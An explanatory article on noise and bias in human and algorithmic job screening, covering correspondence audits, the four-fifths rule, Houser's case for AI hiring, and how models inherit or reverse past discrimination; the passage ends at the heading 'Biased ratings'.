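# Noise and bias in algorithmic hiring, and whether AI can reduce workplace diversity gaps

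## How employers screen applicants, and the case for using AI

Algorithmic hiring is the use of software to find, assess, rank or reject job applicants. The software ranges from keyword filters to machine-learning models, which learn their rules from past data. Most of the dispute concerns screening, the stage that determines who gets an interview or comes to a recruiter's attention at all. Supporters argue that human screeners are inconsistent and prejudiced, and that well-built software would bring more women and members of ethnic minorities into occupations where they are scarce. Critics argue that such software learns discrimination from past hiring records and applies it at scale.

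### From application to offer

Employers usually hire through a series of small decisions, as the US policy group Upturn (2018) pointed out, and software can be used in any of them. *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) divides the process into five stages. First, a hiring manager designs the job and sets out its duties. Recruiters then source candidates by advertising or approaching people directly, screen the applications against the job's requirements, and interview those who pass. Finally, the hiring manager chooses someone to receive an offer.

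Screening removes most applicants. Greenhouse, a company that sells recruiting software, found that 97% of applications never lead to a conversation, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026). Brookings' policy brief *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* describes screening as the stage where developers of hiring software are most active, and often the most important stage.

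Even conventional screening involves some software. *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI interviews, starts from a pipeline in which a generalist recruiter reads each application alongside a score for how well the résumé's keywords match the position. The recruiter has no rubric for combining the two, and the length of the shortlist depends on how many interview slots are free. A hiring manager who knows the field then interviews the shortlisted applicants and passes or fails them.

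Newer résumé-ranking systems do more of the screening. They usually consist of several parts, often from different vendors (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026, *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*). A parser extracts jobs, skills and qualifications, a matching algorithm turns them into a score, and a threshold or ranking determines which applicants the recruiter sees. In the simplest systems, a person writes the scoring rules. Others use supervised learning, which fits a model to past cases with known outcomes so that it can predict the outcomes of new ones. Brookings gives the example of a developer who feeds in current employees' résumés and sales figures. The model finds the words that successful employees tended to use and scores future applicants by them. The recorded outcome, here the sales figure, is called the label. A model trained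 on a different label, such as "was offered the job", would predict recruiters' decisions, which may not reflect how well people work.

Some tools do not use the résumé. Pymetrics sells games that use an applicant's reaction times or memory in scoring traits such as decisiveness. Other tools, including some from HireVue, score recorded video interviews. Such systems may analyse the applicant's words, facial expressions and voice. In an AI interview, software also asks the questions. In the design that *Better Together* examines, this interview takes place before any recruiter has looked at the application, so that the recruiter can read a report of it along with the résumé.

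The newest screening tool is the large language model (LLM), a general text model of the kind behind ChatGPT. It needs no hiring records from the employer. A user gives it a job description and a résumé and instructs it to rate, rank or accept the applicant. Recruiters also use LLMs before and after screening. Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 US recruiters in late 2025 who had used generative AI in hiring. The recruiters generally said the final decision was theirs, but AI had helped define job qualifications, draft interview criteria and summarise what candidates had said. The interviews illustrate how recruiters use these models but not how common this is, since the researchers looked specifically for people who used them.

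### How many employers use such tools

In December 2025 SHRM, an association of human-resources (HR) professionals, surveyed members of its research panel for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. In the survey, 27% said their organisation used AI in recruiting, a higher share than for any other area of HR. Overall, 39% reported AI use somewhere in their HR function, rising to 60% among employers with at least 5,000 staff. These figures are approximate, because SHRM did not weight the answers to match the population of employers and its report gives the number of respondents as both 1,908 and 1,722. The share of these organisations that screen applicants with AI is probably below 27%, since some use AI in recruiting only for other tasks. In SHRM's later account of the results, the most common uses were writing job postings, screening and matching résumés, and scheduling interviews.

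Other surveys from 2026 give far higher numbers. Greenhouse polled 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries and reported that 52% of employers used structured AI interviews. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* covers a survey by the careers company Resume Genius, in which nearly 80% of hiring managers said they used AI. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper with nationally representative data, found that only 18% of firms used AI in any business function around the turn of the year. The share of all US firms that use AI for recruiting should be no higher than that, since recruiting is one of those functions.

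Much of the spread comes from what the surveys count. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) examined the same problem for AI use in general, where estimates for late 2025 ran from 18% to 78%. The 18% estimate counts every firm equally, while the 78% estimate weights firms by their number of employees. Weighting makes a large difference because firms with 250 or more workers make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of the workforce, and the largest firms are also the heaviest users of AI. The Census Bureau's estimate rises from 18% to 32% when its researchers weight by employment. SHRM surveys HR professionals, which leaves out most firms too small to employ one, so its 27% does not necessarily conflict with either number.

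Survey wording also affects how much AI use is reported. When the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI "in producing goods or services" and asked about any business function, reported use among manufacturers rose by 7.5 percentage points. Allen adds that respondents differ in what they know about their firm, and that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report that they use AI. In hiring surveys, a manager who once asked a chatbot to edit a job advertisement can truthfully report using AI.

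The figures on fully automated rejection diverge even more, so no single number deserves much confidence. In the Resume Genius survey, 6% of hiring managers said that AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review, and 19% said that it screened out some candidates under rules that people had set. But WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports another survey in which 65% of hiring managers said that AI rejects applicants before a human has reviewed them.

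### Noise, diversity gaps and the four-fifths rule

Noise is unwanted variation in judgements of the same or equivalent applicants. Two recruiters may disagree about whether to invite the same applicant, or one recruiter may reject a résumé on Friday that they would have accepted on Monday. Bias is systematic error in one direction, as when a bathroom scale always reads two kilograms too heavy. The distinction matters because averaging the ratings of many screeners reduces noise but not any bias they share.

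A diversity gap is the difference between a group's share of a workforce, or of one stage of hiring, and its share of a stated comparison population. Yarger, Payton and Neupane's *Algorithmic Equity in the Hiring of Underrepresented IT Job Candidates* cites a figure of 24% for women's share of technical jobs in the United States. The gap is 26 percentage points if the comparison population is half women, but 6 points if it is a hypothetical pool of qualified applicants that is 30% women. A perfectly fair screen of that pool would not be expected to close the other 20 points.

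The selection rate at a single stage is the share of a group's applicants who pass it. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Suppose 1,000 men and 500 women apply for a set of jobs, and 300 of the men and 105 of the women pass the screen. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70.

US regulators compare this ratio with a benchmark of four-fifths, or 0.8, from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. A ratio below 0.8 ordinarily counts as adverse impact, meaning that a group's selection rate is substantially lower, and an employer may have to justify it under discrimination law. In the example, reaching the benchmark would have required 120 women to pass, rather than 105. Brookings describes the benchmark as a rule of thumb, and in practice the difference in selection rates should also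 be statistically significant. With the same rates but only 200 men and 100 women, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so it would not be significant at the usual 5% level.

The rule also doesn't specify which stage of hiring to measure, as Sharma and Molamohammadi note. The choice can affect whether an employer meets the benchmark. If women's impact ratio is 0.85 at the screen and 0.85 again at the interview, each stage meets the benchmark, but the ratio across both is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, which falls below it.

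### Three senses of bias

People who disagree about whether a hiring tool is biased for or against a group often mean different things by "bias". One meaning is unequal treatment of identical applicants, as when the same résumé fares better under one name than under another. Researchers test for this with correspondence audits, submitting equivalent applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name.

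Bias can also mean prediction errors that differ by group. A tool may be good at telling strong applicants from weak ones among men but poor at it among women, which specialists call differential validity. An overall accuracy figure can hide this. Brookings gives the example of a model that is 95% accurate overall because it is right about everyone in a majority comprising 95% of the population and wrong about everyone else.

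In the third sense, bias is a difference in selection rates, which the impact ratio measures. This is by far the easiest kind to monitor because checking for it does not require knowing how well anyone would have done the job. For the same reason, a difference in selection rates does not by itself show whether the screen made mistakes or the groups of applicants differed in relevant qualifications.

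A tool can pass two of these tests and fail the third. Brookings describes a model that predicts perfectly for one group and no better than chance for another, yet selects both at the same rate. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 40 in each group are suited to the job. The model is not given names or sex, and it relies on résumé items that are equally common in both groups but predict success only among men. It passes 40 men, all of them suited. It also passes 40 women, but on average only 16 of them are suited, and it rejects the other 24 women who would have done well. The impact ratio is 1. A correspondence audit would find nothing either, since changing the name on a résumé would not change its score. Only comparing the model's errors for men and women would reveal the problem, and to do that the employer must know which applicants were suited to the job, including those it rejected.

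### Houser's argument for AI

The fullest early statement of the supporters' case is Kimberly Houser's *Can AI Solve the Diversity Problem in the Tech Industry?* (2019). Houser, a legal scholar then at Oklahoma State University, started from a failure. Large technology companies had published diversity reports since 2014 and spent heavily on training staff to recognise unconscious bias, with little to show for it. Google had trained more than 70,000 employees without changing the proportion of women in its technical workforce, according to Oklahoma State University's *Hiring a diverse workforce with artificial intelligence* (2019), an account of her research. Her argument rests on four premises:

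1. Human hiring decisions are noisy and biased.
2. Software decides more consistently.
3. People can find and reduce the bias in software.
4. Better selection then raises the hiring, promotion and retention of underrepresented groups.

Houser draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in discussing human judgement. In *Artificial Intelligence in Hiring*, her summary of the article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, she describes how a manager whose programmers are 90% male comes to picture the ideal programmer as a man and hires accordingly, which keeps the proportion the same. Interviewers also favour people like themselves, such as fellow Stanford graduates. She cites a study in which replacing a woman's name with a man's on a résumé improved the odds of being hired by 61%. She adds that human decisions are noisy, since the same person's decisions vary from day to day and perhaps from hour to hour.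 People don't correct their bias or noise because they overrate their ability to predict who will do well and notice mainly the evidence that fits their beliefs. She argues that training them about unconscious bias can even make matters worse.

She argues that software can make screening more consistent by applying the same criteria to everyone and withholding information that sets off prejudice. Her examples are programs that anonymize résumés, games that match candidates' skills with jobs, and chatbots that conduct first interviews. Yarger and colleagues describe one such product, Blendoor, which removes names, photographs and dates from candidates' profiles before an employer sees them.

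Houser accepts that skewed data produce skewed results and that programmers, most of them white men, can build their own assumptions into a system, but she argues that these faults can be corrected. If a data set holds 900 records of men and 100 of women, a developer can copy the women's records until the groups balance, or discard some of the men's. If a model is too opaque to follow, an auditor can still measure how much an input such as sex affects the output. Houser also proposes building two models, one with the suspect category and one without, and treating the result as fair if both give the same outcome. That comparison addresses unequal treatment. To address unequal selection rates, vendors test a model for a difference in those rates, remove the inputs that contribute to it, and rebuild the model. Brookings illustrates this with a model that gives credit for playing lacrosse, a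 sport associated in the United States with affluent white men. Houser also wants human auditors to check results and a diverse group of people to build the systems.

The last premise is that fairer screening would produce a more diverse workforce. When asked what would happen if new hires remained mostly white men after every effort to remove bias, Houser replied that research made this unlikely, because employers deciding purely on merit would hire and promote many more women and members of minorities. Their arrival would then begin to change the culture of technology companies. This premise assumes that suitable candidates from these groups are already applying and that current screeners are rejecting them. It also extends to promotion and retention, which depend on much that happens after screening.

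Houser's conclusion follows even if the software is biased, provided that it is less biased than the people whose decisions it replaces and that its remaining bias is easier to correct than theirs.

### The main objection

Critics point out that many screening models learn from an employer's past decisions. If those decisions were discriminatory, a model that predicts them well will discriminate too. In *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention*, Ajunwa argues that employers adopt automation to remove human bias from hiring, but that in some instances it has reproduced and amplified that bias.

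Employers' past decisions shape the data a model learns from. Employers have performance records only for people they hired, and Brookings asks how a model could assess graduates of historically Black colleges if the employer had never hired one. Employers also decide what counts as success. If the measure is a prejudiced manager's performance reviews, a model can predict the reviews accurately and still misjudge how well people did the work. Many critics, including the labour law blog OnLabor, cite the résumé-screening tool that Amazon built from past data and later abandoned.

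On this view, the consistency that Houser counts in software's favour makes bias more harmful, because a biased model affects every applicant it scores, while an equally biased recruiter affects only the applicants they review. Yarger and colleagues warn that algorithms may codify existing biases and leave IT workplaces as homogeneous as they are now.

Houser replies that the data are biased because the people who made the original decisions were prejudiced, and she sees this as a reason to correct the data rather than keep relying on people. Her critics also trace the bias to people, but the two sides disagree about whether a developer who has only records of biased decisions can infer from them what an unbiased screener would have decided.

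## How noisy and how biased human screening is

Houser's first premise is that human hiring decisions are both noisy and biased. The two claims rest on different evidence, and noise and bias have different consequences. Both make screening less accurate, but removing only the noise may widen an employer's diversity gap.

### How bias and noise add up

Suppose an applicant deserves a score of 70 out of 100, and three recruiters give 60, 66 and 72. Their errors are −10, −4 and +2. The bias is the average error, −4. The noise is the scatter of the ratings around their own average, 66. The ratings differ from that average by −6, 0 and +6, so the noise variance is (36 + 0 + 36) / 3 = 24. A common measure of overall inaccuracy is the mean squared error, which here is (100 + 16 + 4) / 3 = 40. This equals the squared bias, 16, plus the noise variance, 24.

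The same identity holds for any set of ratings, with noise expressed as a standard deviation:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Each error is the bias plus that rating's deviation from the average rating. Squaring this sum gives bias², deviation² and a cross-term, 2 × bias × deviation. Deviations from an average sum to zero, so the cross-terms also sum to zero across the ratings.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein built their book *Noise* (2021) around this identity. It implies that a given cut in noise variance reduces the mean squared error by the same amount however large the bias is. In the example, removing all the noise would reduce the mean squared error from 40 to 16, and removing the bias would reduce it to 24.

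Reducing noise in screening can widen diversity gaps. Suppose that men and women are equally qualified, that their true scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and that recruiters underrate every woman by 4 points. If the ratings also contain noise with a standard deviation of 10, a cut-off that passes 20% of men passes about 13% of women, for an impact ratio of 0.65. If the noise is removed but the penalty remains, and the cut-off is reset so that 20% of men still pass, only 10.7% of women pass and the impact ratio falls to 0.54, because the random errors had been diluting the penalty. A more consistent screener therefore helps the underrated group only if it is also less biased.

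### Kinds of noise and how to measure them

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein distinguish several kinds of noise. Level noise is variation in how severe people are on average, as when one recruiter is stricter than another. Pattern noise is disagreement about particular applicants, after allowing for severity. For example, one recruiter may value a career changer whom another distrusts. Occasion noise is the part of pattern noise that comes from passing circumstances such as mood, fatigue or the previous application.

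An employer can measure noise with a noise audit, in which several people independently judge the same cases. Suppose one recruiter scores two applicants 80 and 60, and a colleague scores them 50 and 70. The recruiters' averages are 70 and 60, each 5 points from the overall average of 65, so the level noise variance is 5² = 25. Adjusting for each recruiter's severity changes the first recruiter's scores to 75 and 55 and the second's to 55 and 75. Each adjusted score is 10 points from the applicant's average of 65, so the pattern noise variance is 10² = 100. The total, 125, is the variance of each applicant's original scores, averaged across the two applicants. To measure occasion noise separately, the employer must have the same recruiter judge the same application twice without noticing.

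A noise audit does not require knowing the right score, which is useful in hiring because employers rarely learn how a rejected applicant would have performed. But without the right score, the audit cannot detect a bias that all the recruiters share.

Level noise matters most when different applicants go to different screeners. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied a Fortune 500 firm that randomly assigned applicants for consulting, finance and data science jobs to screeners. Some screeners granted interviews much more readily than others, so an applicant's chances depended partly on which screener they happened to get. The applicants picked by strict screeners had no better hiring outcomes than those picked by lenient ones, which suggests that the strict screeners were not choosing more carefully. If a single recruiter ranks all the applicants and invites the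 top ten, that recruiter's severity makes no difference, and only pattern noise affects who gets an interview.

### How often recruiters and interviewers disagree

*Are recruiters better than a coin flip at judging resumes?* (Lerner and Bergman, 2024) provides the most detailed recent evidence on résumé screening. Aline Lerner runs interviewing.io, a practice-interview company for software engineers, and Peter Bergman led the academic team. They asked 76 technical recruiters to read about 30 résumés each, decide whether they would interview each engineer, and estimate the chance that the engineer would pass a technical interview. Recruiters earned a bonus for accurate predictions. Nearly 500 résumés went to more than one recruiter.

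Two recruiters judging the same résumé gave the same yes-or-no answer 64% of the time. Recruiters said yes to 62% of résumés, so random answers at that rate would agree about 53% of the time (0.62² + 0.38²). The recruiters' agreement was therefore about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect. Their estimates of an engineer's probability of passing differed by 41 percentage points on average. Estimates for a single engineer varied almost as much as estimates for different engineers, with standard deviations of 32 and 34 points.

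Some of the disagreement over whom to interview may reflect differences in what employers wanted rather than noise, since the recruiters answered as they would in their current jobs. That explanation is weaker for the pass estimates, because every recruiter was predicting the same event.

The recruiters were also not very accurate. Their decisions matched the result of the engineer's first practice interview 55% of the time. Engineers they gave a 0–5% chance of passing did so 47% of the time, and those they gave a 95–100% chance did so 64% of the time. A single practice interview is a noisy measure of ability, so even a perfect judge of résumés would have scored well below 100%.

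Other studies of résumés also find limited agreement, though the amount varies. They measure it with kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Lerner's *Resumes suck. Here's the data*, a smaller, earlier study that included engineers as well as recruiters, found a kappa of 0.13. Kickresume, which sells résumé-writing software, gave each recruiter in its study the same 100 pairs of résumés and job advertisements. HRreview's *Research finds that recruiters are not consistent when reviewing resumes* reports an average kappa of 0.49. Agreement may have been higher partly because the recruiters had a specific advertisement to match. Both studies come from companies that sell services to job seekers, and neither used a representative sample of recruiters.

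Evidence on occasion noise in résumé screening is thinner. Kickresume also showed six recruiters the same résumés twice without telling them. Recruiters who judged a candidate a good fit the first time did so again only 40% of the time, according to Employee Benefit News' *Recruiters are choosing resumes more randomly than you think*. How inconsistent this is depends on how often the recruiters approved résumés overall. A 40% rate would be worse than chance for someone who approves half of all résumés, but would show considerable consistency for someone who approves 5%. Avery, Ip, Leibbrandt and Vecci also examined time-of-day and anchoring effects in an experiment with recruiters.

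Conway, Jako and Goodman (1995) combined 111 estimates of agreement between interviewers. When two interviewers sat on the same panel, their ratings had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that the ratings rose and fell in perfect step. When they interviewed the applicant separately, the correlation was 0.53. Huffcutt, Culbertson and Weyhrauch (2013) updated the analysis and found 0.74 and 0.44. The correlation is lower for separate interviews partly because each interviewer asks different questions and hears different answers. Conway and colleagues found that standard questions improved agreement, especially between separate interviews, so an employer can reduce noise without buying software.

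### Recruiters against fixed formulas

A fixed formula has no noise of the kind a noise audit measures, because it always gives the same application the same score, though it may still be a poor formula. Psychologists have compared formulas with experts since the 1950s, and the formulas usually do at least as well. Li and colleagues quote Hastie and Dawes, who surveyed this research and concluded that expert judgement is "virtually never better than a mechanical judgment rule".

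Formulas also predict better than experts in hiring. Kuncel, Klieger, Connelly and Ones (2013) pooled studies in which experts and formulas used information such as test scores and interview ratings to predict job performance. The formulas' predictions correlated 0.44 with later performance, compared with 0.28 for the experts' overall judgements. The experts lost accuracy when they combined the information in their heads, even though they often knew the job and the organisation well.

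Lerner and Bergman trained two standard machine-learning models on a few résumé facts about each engineer, such as years of experience and whether they had worked at a leading technology company, together with race and gender. Both models predicted interview results more accurately than the recruiters did, although one had only a modest advantage. The comparison somewhat favored the models, because they had learned from the results of other practice interviews on the same platform, while the recruiters had no such feedback.

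Human screening left plenty of room for improvement at the firm that Li and colleagues studied. Among applicants who got an interview, a screener's inclination to interview someone had almost no relationship with whether the firm eventually hired that person, and if anything the relationship was negative. Screeners may have been better at rejecting the plainly unsuitable before that stage.

These comparisons measure accuracy. Li and colleagues note that researchers know less about how restricting human judgement affects diversity. Discretion lets recruiters act on prejudice, but it also lets them make allowances for applicants who have overcome hardship.

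### Callback gaps between equivalent applicants

The best evidence of bias, in the sense of unequal treatment, comes from correspondence audits. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, administrative, clerical and customer service jobs in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. For most advertisements they sent four fictitious résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave one of each pair a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They chose the names from Massachusetts birth records and checked that members of the public in Chicago associated them with the intended race.

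Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names, an impact ratio of 0.67, which is well below the four-fifths benchmark. A white name raised the callback rate by about as much as eight additional years of experience. The results for individual advertisements show that bias and apparent randomness can coexist. For 83% of advertisements, nobody received a callback. Employers favoured the white applicants in 8.4% of cases and the Black applicants in 3.5%, so anyone looking at a single vacancy could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the overall pattern.

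Kline, Rose and Walters designed the experiment in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022) to compare companies. Between October 2019 and April 2021, they sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 very large firms. They sampled up to 125 vacancies per firm, each in a different county, so that they could separate company-wide patterns from the habits of one local manager. Each vacancy received up to eight applications.

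About 25.1% of applicants with white names heard from the employer within 30 days, compared with 23.0% of those with Black names. After adjusting for other application characteristics, Kline and colleagues estimated the gap at 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the Black contact rate. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), which used a similar design to audit LLMs, gives the human gap as 1.6 points, but Kline and colleagues' main estimate is 2.1.

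The gap varied considerably between firms. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, and expected no more than 5% of these identifications to be wrong. Those 23 firms accounted for almost 40% of the lost contacts. The other firms may also have been biased, since the data were consistent with all 108 favouring white names at least slightly.

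A follow-up paper, *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024), named 97 of the firms and graded them. Firms with the worst grade contacted white applicants 24% more often than equivalent Black applicants on average, compared with 3% for firms with the best grade. The potential gain from replacing human screeners therefore depends heavily on the employer. The four-fifths rule would be a poor way to find the employers with the most to gain, because a 24% gap gives an impact ratio of 1 / 1.24, or about 0.81, which just meets the 0.8 benchmark.

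These firms took applications through online portals, so software may have influenced some of the decisions. Kline and colleagues found that the gaps differed little between the outside companies that run the portals, and inferred that screening algorithms probably did not cause the differences between firms. The algorithms could still have contributed to the average gap. Firms that contacted applicants from a few central phone numbers had much smaller gaps than firms that called from many numbers, which suggests that how a company organises recruitment can limit bias.

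### Gender bias and changes over time

The wider literature on gender does not show a general preference for men, despite the name-swapping study that Houser cited. *Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) combined 37 US audits from 1990 to 2022, covering 243,202 applications. It found no statistically significant gender discrimination overall, although the results varied by type of occupation. Kline and colleagues also found no significant average gap, but some firms favoured men and others favoured women.

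Occupation explains part of the variation. *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups*, a review of meta-analyses from around the world by Lippens, Neyt and Baert, found that employers have typically favoured men in male-dominated jobs and women in female-dominated ones. Since about 2009, however, employers have tended to prefer women in both female-dominated and balanced occupations, and women have no longer faced significant discrimination at the callback stage in male-dominated ones. This weakens the case that biased résumé screening keeps women out of technical jobs today, though it provides little evidence about interviews or promotion.

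Racial discrimination has proved more persistent. The largest recent meta-analysis, *The cyclicality of hiring discrimination* (Lippens, 2025), covers 283 correspondence audits and about 1.4 million applications. Before any adjustment, Black applicants received on average 25% fewer positive responses than comparable applicants from the majority. That gap is probably overstated, because small studies are more likely to be published when they find a large gap. Correcting for this reduced the gap to 17%, and adjusting for differences in study design and setting reduced it to 11%. For applicants of Middle Eastern or North African origin, the gap was still 32% after both adjustments.

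Earlier meta-analyses that looked for a steady trend generally found that hiring discrimination had neither fallen nor risen, despite decades of legislation and corporate diversity programmes. However, Lippens, Neyt and Baert report that ethnic discrimination fell in France from a very high level and rose in the Netherlands. Lippens found that racial and ethnic discrimination in Western Europe rises when unemployment is high relative to vacancies, but found no such pattern in North America.

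### Prejudice, group averages and mistaken beliefs

Economists have three main explanations for why an employer would treat equivalent applicants differently. In taste-based discrimination, which Gary Becker described in 1957, employers dislike hiring members of a group and will give up some profit to avoid it. They may also be responding to the prejudice of their customers or staff. In statistical discrimination, employers know too little about an applicant and rely on an accurate average for the applicant's group. The third explanation is inaccurate beliefs, where employers rely on a group average that is wrong. Although US law generally treats all three as unequal treatment, they have different remedies. Better information can correct a mistaken belief, but a prejudiced employer may ignore it.

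Any of the explanations could produce a callback gap, so researchers look for situations in which the explanations predict different results. Becker's theory implies that prejudice costs money. Consistent with this, Kline and colleagues found smaller racial gaps at more profitable firms. They also found larger gaps in sectors where jobs involve more social interaction, as one would expect if employers were catering to prejudiced customers. Both findings are correlations across about a hundred firms, which may differ in other ways.

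The economic cycle is another way to test for taste-based discrimination, which should fall in a boom because turning away good applicants costs employers more when workers are scarce. It appears to do so in Western Europe. But Lippens points out that statistical discrimination can either rise or fall in a boom. Relying on outdated beliefs about a group also costs employers more when they are short of applicants.

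Researchers can also vary how much employers know about applicants. If employers use race to fill gaps in their information, a more informative résumé should make race matter less. German employers ask for more extensive application documents than most, and Lippens, Neyt and Baert cite this as one reason ethnic discrimination is lower there. Bertrand and Mullainathan did not find that better credentials narrowed the racial gap. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. However, their published figures imply that a difference this large between the two increases would arise by chance about one time in four.

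Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the standard theories did not explain their full results well. They suggested that some busy employers may stop reading when they see a Black name, so better credentials further down the page would not help. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in Eastern Europe that fits this idea, in which hiring managers paid less attention to résumés with Roma-sounding names.

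The most direct approach is to ask screeners what they believe and compare their answers with their decisions and with later outcomes. In Lerner and Bergman's study, recruiters were 21% more likely to want to interview Black or Hispanic engineers than others with similar résumés, but they did not rate those engineers as more likely to pass the technical interview. Their preference therefore did not come from a belief about ability, and Lerner and Bergman suspect that it reflected employers' diversity goals. The result also shows that recruiters are not always biased against minorities.

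Researchers can detect mistaken beliefs about people by comparing predictions with records of later performance. Li and colleagues cite work by Benson and co-authors in which managers wrongly judged women to have less potential than men. Correspondence audits cannot support this comparison because their applicants are fictitious.

### What callback audits leave out

Fictitious applicants cannot attend interviews, so an audit does not show who would have received an offer or at what salary. Lippens, Neyt and Baert report that ethnic discrimination appears to almost triple by the interview stage, and that it is only weakly correlated with discrimination at the callback stage. A firm that screens résumés fairly may therefore still be biased in its interviews.

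Audits are also mostly limited to advertised entry-level jobs, which leaves out senior positions and jobs people find through personal contacts. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that some employers may not notice what a name signals and that many Black applicants do not have distinctive names. Audits do not test for the other two senses of bias, unequal prediction errors and unequal selection rates among real applicants.

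Callbacks reflect more than the employer's attitude. In *Delegation in Hiring*, Cowgill and Perkowski (2024) hired 54 recruiters to review 16 fictitious applications each for a software engineering job, and randomly varied both the applicants and the hiring managers who would interview them. The recruiters based about two-thirds of their decision on how they expected the employer to respond, and about one-third on whether the applicant seemed likely to accept an offer. An applicant may miss a callback because the recruiter expects them to turn the job down. The same applicant's results also varied widely with the hiring manager, particularly for Black and female applicants. This variation adds to those applicants' uncertainty, even where the average gap is small.

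A rough calculation suggests how much a fairer screen could change. Suppose that 10% of applicants are Black and are as well qualified as the others. At the callback rates that Bertrand and Mullainathan found, Black applicants would make up 6.9% of those called back. At the rates that Kline and colleagues found, they would make up 9.2%. Removing the entire callback gap would raise their share by about three percentage points in the first case and by less than one in the second. The average callback gap between men and women is close to zero, so a screen that treated equivalent men and women identically would change little across employers as a whole, though it could still matter at the firms that favour men.

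## How a hiring model learns past discrimination

When recruiters call back fewer applicants from one group, the employer's records reflect that pattern, and many screening models learn from such records. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) gave an influential account of how a model can discriminate without anyone intending it. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) had already set out the argument for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces workplace discrimination law.

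To build a hiring model, a developer first turns "good employee" into a measurable label, then gathers examples of past applicants or employees and fits a model to the recorded facts about them. Bias can enter through the label, the selection of examples or the recorded facts, and fitting the model does not remove it.

### One set of hires, three labels

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job with similar résumés, and 40 in each group would do the job well. Recruiters also speak to the applicants but don't record what they learn. In each group, ten people make an excellent impression, and nine of them would do well. Another ten make a good impression, and seven of them would do well. Of the other 80, 24 would do well. Recruiters hire all 20 people from group A who made an excellent or good impression, but they hold group B to a higher standard and hire only the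 ten who made an excellent one.

A model trained on the label "was hired" predicts 20% for group A and 10% for group B. These predictions describe the recruiters' behaviour correctly but are wrong as estimates of who can do the job. A cut-off can widen the gap. If the employer rejects everyone who scores below 15%, nobody from group B gets through, whereas the recruiters hired ten. Real models use other inputs that spread out the scores within each group, so they would rarely exclude a whole group.

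Suppose the developer uses measured job performance instead. Only the 30 hires have a performance record. Of these, 16 of the 20 from group A and 9 of the 10 from group B did well, so the model predicts an 80% chance of doing well for group A and 90% for group B, which gives group B an advantage instead of a penalty.

The model still has no outcomes for the 170 rejected applicants, 55 of whom would have done well, including 31 from group B. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Both predictions are also far above the true 40%, because the hires were not typical applicants. If the developer counts every rejected applicant as a failure, group B again gets the lower prediction.

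| Label | Records used | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was hired | All 200 applicants | 20% | 10% |
| Was hired and did well | All 200 applicants | 16% | 9% |
| Did well | The 30 hires | 80% | 90% |
| Would do well (unknown to the employer) | – | 40% | 40% |

### When biased selection favours the disadvantaged group

Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, proved that this reversal is no accident of the numbers. In their model, a manager predicts an applicant's performance Y from recorded characteristics X, unrecorded information U and group membership R, where R is 1 for the disadvantaged group and 0 otherwise. The manager hires the applicant if

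E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c + τR

Here c is the ordinary bar and τ is the extra amount that the manager demands of the disadvantaged group. A model trained on the performance of those hired estimates

E[Y | X, R, hired] = μ + E[U* | X, R, U* ≥ c + τR − μ]

The first term, μ, is the true average performance of all applicants with that recorded profile. U* is the amount by which the unrecorded information moves the manager's prediction above or below μ. A larger τ raises the minimum U* needed to be hired, so the people hired have a higher average U*, and the model's prediction for their group rises. The prediction for the other group stays the same. In the example, μ is 40%, and the average U* among hires is 40 points in group A and 50 in group B.

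With either of the other two labels, the model's predictions for the disadvantaged group instead fall as the manager becomes more biased. Rambachan and Roth call this bias inheritance, and the earlier pattern bias reversal. Both patterns still hold when the manager's judgement contains random noise, under some conditions on the noise's distribution. In a separate model by the economist Bo Cowgill, noise in past decisions helps software to improve on them.

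Rambachan and Roth checked their results in a simulation based on New York police stops from 2008 to 2013, with the decision to search someone standing in for the decision to hire. They deleted some recorded searches to imitate officers with different degrees of bias against African Americans. As the simulated bias grew, models trained on whether searches found contraband put fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while models trained on the decision to search put more of them there. The simulation confirms the logic with realistic data, but it does not show how often hiring models reverse bias.

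The reversal requires that managers use relevant information that the records lack, that their bias take the form of a higher bar, and that the performance measure itself be unbiased. Stereotypes, or noisier judgements of one group, could have other effects. Even if all three conditions hold, the result concerns only the direction in which bias pushes the predictions, which may still be inaccurate or unfair. If an employer instead sets a lower bar for a group, as the recruiters in Lerner and Bergman's study seemed to do for Black and Hispanic engineers, a model trained on its hires' performance may underrate that group.

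### Biased ratings

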